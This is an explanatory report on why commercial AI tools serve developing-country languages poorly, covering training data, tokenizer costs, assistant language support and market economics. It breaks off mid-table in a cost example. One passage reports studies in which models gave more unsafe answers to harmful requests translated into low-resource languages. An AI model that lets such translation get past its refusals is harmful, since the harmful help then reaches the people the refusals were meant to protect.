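# Commercial AI tools and the neglect of developing-country languages, contexts and markets

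## How AI products depend on language data, and who has little of it

Companies that sell AI products, such as chatbots, translation apps and voice assistants, build them first for the languages and customers that bring in money. In many developing countries, the same products work less well, cost more to use or are unavailable. ("Developing countries" here means those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, which range from Malawi to Brazil and hold most of the world's people.) One reason is that companies expect little revenue from a language whose speakers have little to spend. Another is that AI systems learn a language from examples, and for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages, few examples exist in machine-readable form.

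Many of these products now rely on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and write text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers build these models in several steps, and a language with little data is at a disadvantage in nearly all of them.

### From web page to chatbot

Developers begin by collecting text, mostly from the web. Many start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and gives the copies away. The largest AI companies do not publish what they do with this text, but a team from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, and the Swiss university EPFL has described its method in full. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team turned 96 Common Crawl archives, the latest from April 2024, into training text for more than 1,000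 languages.

About 40% of the documents were in English, and the team left those to a separate collection. The team then used software to guess the main language of each remaining page. Such software can only choose from a fixed list of labels. One widely used program has 176 labels, and the one the team chose has 1,880. A page in a language that isn't on the list is either deleted or filed under another language. These programs still do poorly even for many languages on their lists, especially on messy web pages. That finding led to *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages that native speakers labelled by hand.

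The errors affect small collections most. Pages in a major language can outnumber those in a minor one by thousands to one, so even a low error rate on the major language fills the minor one's collection with text in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues note that such pages make up more than 90% of the documents in some collections. For Swahili, the best results came from discarding almost 65% of the pages that the software had labelled as Swahili. The team then removed duplicates and applied quality filters, which look at features such as average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Filter rules tuned for English work poorly for other languages, because words are shorter in Chinese and longer in German, for example. The team trained 207 small models to find out how to adapt the rules automatically.

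The finished collection covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them contain 10,000 documents or more. In 70% of all the combinations, over half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Scripture and encyclopaedia articles have little in common with the questions a user might ask about a bank loan or a sick child.

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a system built around Latin-script languages splits text in other scripts into many more tokens, and these can fail to match the structure of the language. The extra tokens also raise the price, because companies bill by the token.

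During training, a model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. Recent models have trained on trillions of tokens, while all the Swahili in FineWeb2 comes to 570 million words. A model can still work in a language with little data, because training on many languages lets it carry over what they share. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), gives Spanish and Italian as an example. How much a language gains presumably depends on whether it has a close, well-documented relative. Italian has several, but Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, is only distantly related to Arabic.

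A newly trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case questions with good answers. Where nobody had written such examples, developers often translated English ones by machine. Koyejo's group found that Vietnamese systems built on translated text often failed because the phrasing was so unnatural that the text made no sense as a whole, even though the individual words did. Fine-tuning is also one of the cheaper ways for outsiders to adapt an existing model to a neglected language, but it requires the same scarce examples.

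Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training carries over imperfectly between languages. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for CEPA, a policy institute, points to studies in which models gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests translated into a low-resource language than to the same requests in English.

Testing comes last and usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For *ABAQUS*, an index of resources for 8,168 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) checked nine large multilingual benchmarks and found only 210 languages in any of them. The number of languages with a benchmark is higher, because the index leaves out benchmarks made for a single language family. Still, developers may never learn that their model fails in a language it wasn't tested in.

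### Low-resource does not mean small

Researchers usually call a language low-resource when little digital text or recorded speech exists to train AI on, however many people speak it. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 research papers that use the term and found no agreed definition. Some papers defined it by the amount of labelled data, others by native speakers, trained linguists, software tools or political standing. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, puts over 90% of the world's languages in the category, so the label reveals little about any one of them.

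FineWeb2 contains at least sixty times as much text in Danish as in Hausa, though Danish has less than a tenth as many speakers. Danish has about six million. African Business' *Not lost in translation* estimates that Hausa has more than 70 million across West Africa, while the World Bank estimates 94 million in Nigeria alone. FineWeb2 has 151 gigabytes of Danish text. Hausa is not among its 80 largest languages, the smallest of which has 2.4 gigabytes.

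| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| German | 262.3 | 1,510 |
| Danish | 28.1 | 151 |
| Hindi | 11.2 | 121 |
| Bengali | 6.2 | 87 |
| Burmese | 0.85 | 12 |
| Swahili | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Welsh | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| Amharic | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Hausa | not among the 80 largest | under 2.4 |

Letters in Hindi, Bengali, Burmese and Amharic script take up more storage than Latin ones, so word counts are a fairer comparison than storage size. Danish has more words of web text than Hindi and Bengali combined. Koyejo puts the number of Swahili speakers at 200 million, which means Swahili has about three words of web text per speaker, compared with about 4,700 for Danish. Welsh, with fewer than a million speakers, has nearly as many words in total as Swahili.

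Among languages for which figures exist, those with more speakers tend to have more resources, but the relationship is loose. Massoud and Ahmadi report a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their speaker numbers would predict because institutions and volunteers have worked on them for years. Some of the scarcity in other languages comes from how researchers classify material. Malay, with roughly 250 million speakers on a broad count, scores 24 out of 100, while Indonesian, which belongs to the same language continuum, ranks eleventh in the world, because researchers classify most of the shared material as Indonesian.

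### How the web divides among languages

The World Bank reports that English accounted for 42.6% of pages in Common Crawl's February 2026 archive, followed by Russian (6.2%), German (5.8%), Japanese (5.7%), Chinese (5.0%), and Spanish and French (4.5% each). About a quarter of pages were in other languages or in a language the software could not determine. Most Spanish speakers live in middle-income Latin America, so developing countries do not always lack data in their main language. The gaps are worst for other languages. In *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), World Bank economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. The languages of wealthy countries have extensive coverage, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries fall short even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

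These shares are approximate. Mahler puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% in August 2026, but W3Techs counts whole sites, so a site with a million pages counts the same as one with ten. Common Crawl counts pages by their main language, but its software can distinguish only 160 languages, so it has no figures for the thousands of others. The organisation also concedes that its data "has always been biased towards English", so part of the imbalance may come from which pages it copies rather than from the web itself. Hausa and Amharic still have tiny shares on any count.

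The imbalance may also reinforce itself. Jan Buys, who works on language models at the University of Cape Town, argues in African Business that languages with good AI tools become more useful online, which leads to more text in those languages and then to better tools. This is plausible, but there has been little time to observe it.

### Four kinds of neglect

A complaint that AI companies neglect a language can mean four different things, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

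An AI product may not be available in a user's language. In 2025 South Africa's health department endorsed a WhatsApp chatbot for young people about HIV prevention, sex and mental health. It works only in English, although the country has 11 official written languages.

Even when an AI product is available in a language, it may cost more to use because the same message can take more tokens than in another language. Some of the expense is outside the AI companies' control. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that in low-income countries a five-gigabyte mobile data package takes more than 15% of an average person's budget. They list connectivity, digital skills and computing power alongside language data as conditions for using AI, so even a chatbot that worked perfectly in Hausa would not meet the other three.

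A product can also cost the same but work worse. For example, Koyejo describes systems that produced Vietnamese a user would have found odd or wrong.

Finally, a product may ignore local circumstances even when it has no language problem. Google Health built a tool that screens photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. The World Bank recounts that in Thai clinics the tool rejected more than 20% of the nurses' images because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics. Nurses went back to reading patients' written histories and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the condition.

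These distinctions matter when a developer announces that a model "supports" a certain number of languages, because the claim rules out only the first of the four kinds of neglect. Often it means only that the training data contained some text in the language, perhaps a few dozen pages of scripture. Massoud and Ahmadi looked at eleven multilingual models whose makers disclose their coverage. About 29% of the world's languages appear on at least one model's list, but only 2.6% appear in any of the benchmarks that could check the claim. Where tests did exist, the number of models listing a language was only weakly related to results, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for machine translation and 0.21 for a test of logical inference, each across roughly 800 languages. The correlation was 0.57 for reading comprehension, but that test covered only 112 languages, most of which have more data. Few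 African languages have even nominal support. A 2025 comparison of 20 language models, summarised by African Business, found that 41 African languages were supported by at least one model and only four (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) were handled consistently.

### Second languages and mixed sentences

Counting speakers of neglected languages overstates the number of people whom AI cannot serve, because many of those speakers also use a language with plenty of data. Kenya's official languages are Swahili and English. An office worker in Dakar can write to a chatbot in French, and one in Maputo can use Portuguese. FineWeb2 holds 221 billion words of French and 110 billion of Portuguese. This helps people who went to school in the official language far more than those who did not. It can also leave less data in local languages. In Indigenous communities where English or Spanish has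 taken over for technology and chatting, less text appears in the local language, according to one of the papers that Nigatu and colleagues reviewed.

An official language can have far more data than the language people speak. FineWeb2 contains 33 billion words of formal written Arabic but only 345 million of Egyptian Arabic, the everyday speech of the most populous Arab country.

Many people switch languages within a single sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A shopkeeper in Nairobi, for example, may use English words for money and machines in a Swahili message. Software for collecting web text usually assigns each page one main language and discards pages when its confidence is low, so a page that is half Swahili and half English can be classified as English or discarded.

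Direct evidence on how models handle mixed sentences is scarce. In the closest test, cited by the World Bank, researchers replaced one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its everyday equivalent. When the substitute was Egyptian, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. Both words were Arabic, so the effect of switching between unrelated languages could differ. It might reduce accuracy more, or less if the borrowed word is English, the language models have been trained on most.

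## How companies choose languages: phone assistants and the size of a market

Phone and voice assistants show how companies choose languages, because the companies publish which languages they support. A chatbot will attempt a reply in almost any language a user types, but an assistant also has to understand speech, act on it (by setting an alarm or ordering dinner, for example) and often answer aloud. So its maker decides language by language whether to offer it.

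### What the assistants support in late 2026

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for writing, translation and picture editing. On iOS 27, the iPhone software released in September 2026, Apple offers it in 16 languages, most of them from rich countries. Apple added Danish, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese in an update to the previous version of iOS, according to 9to5Mac. Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Swahili are still missing.

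Apple is also replacing its voice assistant, Siri. The new version, Siri AI, came out in English on 14 September, and Apple planned to add five more languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* lists the older Siri's 22 languages by country. They included Finnish, Malay and Thai but not Polish, Indonesian or Filipino.

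Amazon (2026) reports that Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its voice assistant, had reached 13 countries by the end of October. Their main languages are English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi. In India, Alexa+ works in English and Hindi (Business Standard, *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access*, 2026).

Samsung has a longer list. In July 2026 its phones could help with writing in 41 languages and translate calls and conversations in 22, according to Samsung's *Galaxy AI*. Its voice assistant, Bixby, understood only nine.

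Google offers AI in several products, so one column of a table cannot describe its language coverage. Its Gemini assistant launched in India as a phone app in English and nine Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali, according to Google's *Gemini in India*. In early 2026, Google also extended the AI summaries in its search engine to 13 African languages. TechCabal's *Google’s AI search now works in Yoruba and Hausa for Nigerian users* reported that these include Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

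The table compares the other three companies. Speaker numbers include second-language speakers. Income is economic output per person in 2024, in US dollars, for the country with the most speakers. Both are rounded, and estimates for Swahili and Hausa vary widely.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Income per head | Older Siri | Apple Intelligence | Alexa+ | Galaxy AI, calls | Galaxy AI, writing |
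|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 5 | $87,000 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Danish | 6 | $72,000 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Finnish | 5 | $53,000 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Polish | 40 | $25,000 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Turkish | 90 | $16,000 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Vietnamese | 95 | $4,700 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Filipino (Tagalog) | 87 | $4,000 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
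| Hindi | 600 | $2,700 | only mixed with English | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bengali | 270 | $2,600 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Swahili | up to 200 | $1,200 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Hausa | 70–94 | $1,100 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Amharic | 60 | $1,100 | no | no | no | no | no |

Swahili, Hausa and Amharic have a "yes" in one of their 15 entries, although together they have more than 300 million speakers on the higher counts. Six of the ten entries for Danish and Norwegian are "yes", and those two languages have about 11 million speakers combined.

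How much a feature costs to build also matters. Apple supplies keyboards for Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and even for Chochenyo, a Californian language whose last native speaker died in the 1930s. Autocorrection needs a good word list, and Apple offers it for Filipino but not for the three African languages. Predictive typing needs even more data, and Apple offers it for Hindi and Bengali but not for Filipino. Siri was not available in any of these languages.

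### Where income is a poor guide

Income explains the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Apple Intelligence supports Vietnamese but not Finnish. Google lists 14 languages in which Android users cannot call up Gemini by saying "Hey Google", including Finnish, Hebrew, Greek and Estonian, but not Hindi. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, some of them in the very rich Gulf states, but Apple has given no date for adding it to Apple Intelligence, according to the technology site tbreak (2026).

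Samsung seems to give more weight to how many people speak a language. Its phones translate calls in Filipino and Gujarati but not in Danish or Norwegian. When it added the two Asian languages, it pointed out that about 87 million people use Filipino daily and 62.5 million speak Gujarati, according to PhoneArena's *Galaxy AI keeps growing*.

Amazon launched Alexa+ in India on 16 September, before launching it in Japan on 29 October, although income per head is about twelve times as high in Japan. Part of the reason may be that people use Alexa almost as much in India as in Japan. Telecompaper's *Amazon launches AI-powered virtual assistant Alexa+ in India* cites Amazon's figure of more than 9 billion interactions a year in India. Amazon reports nearly 30 billion in Japan over three years, or an average of just under 10 billion a year.

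Rich customers can also miss out for reasons unrelated to language. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the European Union because regulators had not accepted its plans for complying with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. Apple Intelligence supports Chinese, but regulation has kept it out of mainland China.

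### A simple model of the decision

A company that cares only about profit will add a language when

speakers × share who would use it × (revenue per user − running cost per user) > fixed cost

with all the money counted per year. Revenue can come from subscriptions, advertising, or extra sales of phones and groceries. The running cost is mostly the computing needed to answer requests, and it rises if a language takes more tokens than English. The fixed cost covers data, testing and support, and it is much the same for ten thousand users as for ten million.

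Amazon's work on Japanese shows some of what goes into the fixed cost. Its engineers, linguists and speech scientists worked with local staff on problems such as the word *daijōbu*, which can mean "I'm fine", "yes, please" or "no, thank you". Amazon also needs Japanese partners to take restaurant bookings and deliver food, and little of that work can be reused in Brazil.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the model treats a small rich market and a large poor one.

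| | Small rich market | Large poor market |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 6 million | 80 million |
| Share who would use it | 30% | 5% |
| Users | 1.8 million | 4 million |
| Revenue per user | $40 | $6 |
| Running cost per user | $10 | $5 |
| Earnings before fixed cost | $54 million | $4 million |
| Fixed cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Profit or loss | $44 million profit | $6 million loss |

The poor market has more than twice as many users, but each one brings in only a dollar more than they cost. Fairly small changes would reverse the decision. The company would break even if revenue per user rose from $6 to $7.50. It would make a profit if the running cost per user fell to $2, or if 15% of speakers used the product rather than 5%. But if the running cost rose to $7, the company would lose a dollar on every user, and a larger population would increase the loss.

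Even a profitable language may have to wait, because a company has a limited number of speech engineers and will probably assign them to the $44 million market before one that would make $2 million. The model therefore partly describes the order in which companies add languages.

### What a user is worth

Companies rarely publish what a user in each region brings in. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did so until early 2024. In the last quarter of 2023, its average revenue per Facebook user was:

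| Region | Revenue per user, October–December 2023 |
|---|---|
| US and Canada | $68.44 |
| Europe | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 |
| Rest of the world, including Africa and Latin America | $4.50 |

One user in the US or Canada brought in as much revenue as 15 users in the last group. These figures are mostly advertising revenue from a social network, so they are a better guide to the ratio between regions than to what an assistant would earn.

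If everyone used the service, 80 million Hausa speakers at the last group's average would bring in $360 million a quarter, more than the $139 million from 6 million Danish speakers at the European average. The real gap in revenue per person is presumably much wider than the gap between these averages, because Denmark is richer than most of Europe and Nigeria is poorer than Brazil or Mexico, which are in the same group. The share of speakers who would use the product probably matters as much as revenue per person.

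The share of a language's speakers that a company can count as its market depends on what the company sells. Apple Intelligence requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so its market among Hausa speakers is limited to those who own an expensive recent phone. Google earns most of its money from advertising and can reach anyone with a cheap Android phone and an internet connection. This may be why Google offers AI search in Hausa while Apple offers only a keyboard.

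The price of Alexa+ is a poor guide to how much Amazon expects to earn from Indian users. After a free trial, Indians without a full Prime membership will pay 2,000 rupees a month, about the same as the US price of $19.99 (Amazon 2026). Over a year, that is almost a tenth of average income in India, so few people are likely to pay it. Full Prime members get Alexa+ at no extra cost, so Amazon presumably expects to make its money from memberships and shopping. Other AI companies have made cheap offers to Indian users, which suggests they too value those users for more than this year's subscriptions.

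### What the model leaves out

The model counts every speaker as a new customer, but many of the richest speakers of a neglected language already use the product in English or French. Apple offered Siri to Indians in English, and in 2023 it let them mix English with Hindi and other Indian languages, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 17 Beta Adds Support for Bilingual Siri Queries* (2023). Amazon also launched Alexa in India in English, although more than 600 million Indians speak Hindi, according to The Next Web's *Amazon invites Indian users to beta-test a Hindi version of Alexa+*. When a company adds Hindi, it mainly gains customers who could not or would not use English, and they are poorer on average. This does not fully explain how companies choose languages, because Apple supports Danish even though most Danes speak English well. Perhaps losing even a few Danish customers to a rival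 would cost Apple more than the translation.

A company may also hesitate to pay for data that its rivals can use. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* points out that one organisation can share language data without losing the use of it. If a company pays people to record Hausa and then publishes the recordings, its competitors can train on them for free, which economists call free riding. Suppose that three companies with different products could each earn $4 million from the same $10 million worth of Hausa data and testing. Together they would earn $12 million, more than the cost, but none would pay for it alone.

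The company could keep the recordings private, but then the next organisation has to collect its own. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that advises pregnant women and new mothers, adapted its service with more than a million real questions and answers. The Center for Global Development cites this as an example of how costly such work is. Such data usually stay inside the organisation that gathered them. Even when they are shared, others often cannot rely on them because nobody has checked them thoroughly enough.

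Products improve faster once they have users, because users' requests and corrections show developers where a system fails. The languages that companies launch first therefore pull further ahead. Amazon tried to get some of this information early by inviting Indian customers to test Alexa+ in Hindi before the launch. TechCabal reported that Google chose its 13 African search languages by search volume. This is a sensible measure of demand, but it favours languages that Google already serves fairly well, because people have little reason to search in a language that gives them poor results.

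The people who judge a product's quality often work far from its users. The Center for Global Development argues that staff in Silicon Valley cannot tell whether a system makes sense to farmers in rural Congo, where people speak Swahili differently from Kenyans on the coast. A company with no testers in Congo may not know it has a problem, let alone what it would cost to fix.

### Money, speakers or languages

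In 2022, before today's chatbots existed, Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig published *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, a survey of research on translation, question answering, speech synthesis and other tasks. They found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers dealing with that language better than the number of speakers did. The systems they surveyed are now out of date, but their method of scoring coverage is still useful.

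The score, M, is a weighted average over all languages:

M = Σ d × u, where d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

Here u measures how well the technology works in a language, as a share of the best attainable performance, and n is the number of people who speak it. The weight d is the language's share of total demand. The exponent τ (tau) expresses a value judgement. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, so Hindi counts for about 100 times as much as Danish. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, because any number to the power of zero is one. Replacing n with the speakers' total income, again with τ = 1, gives a score closer to what a company cares about.

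Three invented languages show how far the scores can differ.

| Language | Speakers | Income per head | Quality (u) | Weight by money | Weight by speakers | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | $50,000 | 0.9 | 92.5% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| B | 100 million | $2,000 | 0.4 | 7.4% | 66.2% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 million | $2,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 33.3% |
| **Score (M)** | | | | **0.86** | **0.56** | **0.47** |

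All three columns describe the same technology, which is nearly complete when scored by money but less than half complete when scored by languages. Raising language B to the quality of A would add 0.33 to the score weighted by speakers but only 0.04 to the score weighted by money, so a company guided by revenue has little reason to improve B.

Samsung's figures show the same effect. The company estimates that the 22 languages it supports for calls cover nearly 74% of the world's population, according to PhoneArena, but they make up about 0.3% of the world's 7,000 languages. Both figures are calculated as if the feature worked perfectly in every supported language (u = 1).

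### Will falling costs close the gap?

An optimist would say that, according to the model, even the large poor market in the example will eventually become profitable without help from governments or donors, because both running and fixed costs will fall. Computing is getting cheaper, and training on many languages at once reduces the data each one needs.

Recent launches support this view. Google first offered Indians Search Live, which lets people talk to its search engine, in English and Hindi. In March 2026 it extended the service to every language in which its chatbot-style search was available. Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026) attributes the expansion to a new voice model that handles many languages by design. Adding each language separately would presumably have taken much longer. Google also used speech models trained on several languages together when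 it added voice typing in 12 more African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

Apple is adding languages too, though more slowly. With iOS 27 it is adding keyboards for Zulu, Afrikaans and Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America. It is also expanding its translation app from 21 to 30 languages and accents, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Schlaepfer, writing for CEPA, argues instead that competition between companies and between countries draws money into a few frontier models, the most capable of their time, which developers optimise for a small set of dominant languages. He says market forces have not brought better coverage of other languages and are unlikely to, and that the gap will widen the longer it lasts. His claim that market forces have not improved coverage now looks too strong, because Google has put AI search into Hausa and Amazon has launched Alexa+ in Hindi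 without being forced to.

The Center for Global Development is more cautious. It accepts that companies have made many linguistic advances but doubts that these will reach the poorest people soon enough, because those people may never bring in much revenue, even for local companies. It also warns that products in newly listed languages may be too unreliable for medical or farming advice. Google's launches address the concern about reach better than the concern about reliability.

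Falling costs also help large languages much more than small ones. In the earlier example, cutting the running cost from $5 to $2 per user made a language with 80 million speakers profitable. If the speakers of a language with one million speakers had the same habits, 50,000 of them would use the product, bringing in $300,000 a year. Even if computing were free, a company would make a profit only if it could collect the data, test the product and support its users for less than that.

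## What the same message costs in different languages

Many people use a chatbot for free or for a fixed monthly fee, but businesses and charities that build services on a commercial language model usually pay for each token they send and each token the model returns. The same message takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so an advice line can cost several times as much to run in Amharic as in English.

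Researchers first measured this gap systematically in 2023. According to *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Orevaoghene Ahia and colleagues examined how this affected bills in 22 languages. Somide audited 20 African languages on newer systems, and Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam did the same for 25 Indian language-script combinations in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026).

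### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces called its vocabulary. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) demonstrates the method on the phrase "she shakes shoes", using a dot to mark each space.

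| Step | Text after the step | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s h e · s h a k e s · s h o e s | 16 |
| Join s and h | sh e · sh a k e s · sh o e s | 13 |
| Join · and sh | sh e ·sh a k e s ·sh o e s | 11 |
| Join e and s | sh e ·sh a k es ·sh o es | 9 |

A commercial tokenizer continues until it has 100,000 pieces or more, and by then common English words are single tokens. Letter sequences that were rare in the sample never become pieces. With the small vocabulary above, "shoes" takes three tokens, while the made-up word "kaho" takes four, one for each letter.

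Tokenizers can split text in rare scripts into even smaller pieces. Most current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, but a letter in the Hindi, Odia or Amharic script takes three. If the sample contained almost no text in a script, a single letter of it can become three tokens.

Part of the problem comes from a programming rule rather than a shortage of text. Before joining any pieces, the software splits the sample into words. A rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-2 in 2019 treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Hindi, Nepali, Tamil and many other Asian languages, most vowels are marks attached to a consonant, and the Unicode text standard does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore splits the word "Nepali", written in its own script, into six pieces that later steps cannot join.

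Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule. The old rule produced 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one 1.58. Under the old rule, raising the share of Nepali in the sample from 5% to 95% changed the count by only 1.7%, so collecting more Nepali text would have helped little. OpenAI had corrected the rule by the time it released GPT-4o in 2024. Regmi and colleagues still found the old rule in 63% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models they could classify, though it does no harm in a model that handles only English. Correcting the rule isn't always enough. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has the corrected rule but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to how little text in the script its tokenizer was trained on.

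### Measuring the token premium

English averages about 1.22 tokens per word on the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share. Tokens per word is useful for comparing tokenizers in one language but misleading for comparing languages, because some languages express more in a single word. For example, the Swahili word *nitakupenda* means "I will love you".

The token premium avoids this problem. It is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same text needs in English, so a premium of 2 doubles the bill. The two measures are related as follows:

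premium = (tokens per word ÷ English tokens per word) × (number of words ÷ number of English words)

Somide divides a language's tokens per word by English's and calls the result a premium. For Amharic on the GPT-5 tokenizer, the premium is 7.36. Churchill and Skiena compared total tokens for sentences from the same collection and found a ratio of 5.91. The difference suggests that the Amharic translations have about a fifth fewer words than the English originals.

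Both audits count tokens in FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that professional translators put into some 200 languages. Because the content is the same in every language, most of the difference in token counts comes from the language, its script and the tokenizer. The translator's choices also affect the counts slightly. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

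A tokenizer can also have a low premium by splitting English into too many tokens, because the English count is the denominator. Câmara reports that a tokenizer built for Portuguese has lower premiums than six international ones for 11 of 13 Global South languages written in Latin script. But Portuguese takes only 0.64 times as many tokens as English with that tokenizer, so the tokenizer probably splits English into unusually many pieces. Its advantage in actual token counts may be much smaller, or absent.

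### What the audits found in India

Arimbur and colleagues work for Havon AI, a Mumbai company that has built its own tokenizer, but this audit covers only other organisations' products. They tested nine tokenizers but not those of Claude and Gemini, whose makers do not publish them. Sarvam, in the last column, is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam 105B |
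|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the premium for Hindi by two thirds. The premium for Odia also fell, but Odia still needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali, the language of a neighbouring state. The premium for Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki, rose slightly. Mizo uses the Latin script and still has a premium of about 1.8 or more on every model in the table, so the Latin script does not help much when a language has little text online.

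### What they found in Africa

Somide tested 11 tokenizers on 20 languages, using FLORES-200 for 19 of them and news text for Nigerian Pidgin. All 19 FLORES-200 languages needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. On the GPT-5 tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times the English figure. Hausa had the lowest ratio, 1.35, about the same as Afrikaans, and N'Ko, a West African language with its own script, had the highest, 8.92.

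Somide's figures compare tokens per word, so they can rank languages by cost incorrectly. Câmara used the same tokenizer to count the total tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English (Somide) | Total tokens, relative to English (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Igbo | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
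| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | not tested |

Zulu looks much more expensive than Hausa per word but cheaper in total. This is partly because the texts differ, but Zulu also expresses in one long word what takes several in Hausa or English, so the total is the figure needed for planning a budget.

Yoruba takes many tokens for a language in Latin script, probably because its tone marks and dotted letters are rare in the text that tokenizers learn from. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of programming help into five languages. Yoruba had the highest premium on GPT-4o, 2.37, ahead of Tamil, Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, although the Yoruba text was machine-translated. Câmara's figure of 3.14 for Yoruba may be too high, because the same study puts Vietnamese, which also has many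 accents, at 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 with the same tokenizer. Perhaps the files Câmara used store accents separately from their letters, which would add tokens.

### A customer-service bot in Marathi

Arimbur and colleagues convert their premiums into dollar costs using a hypothetical customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. An English chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

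| | Tokens per month | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100,000 × 800 = 80 million | $2.50 | $200 |
| Output | 100,000 × 400 = 40 million | $10.00 | $400 |
| Total | 120 million | | $600 |

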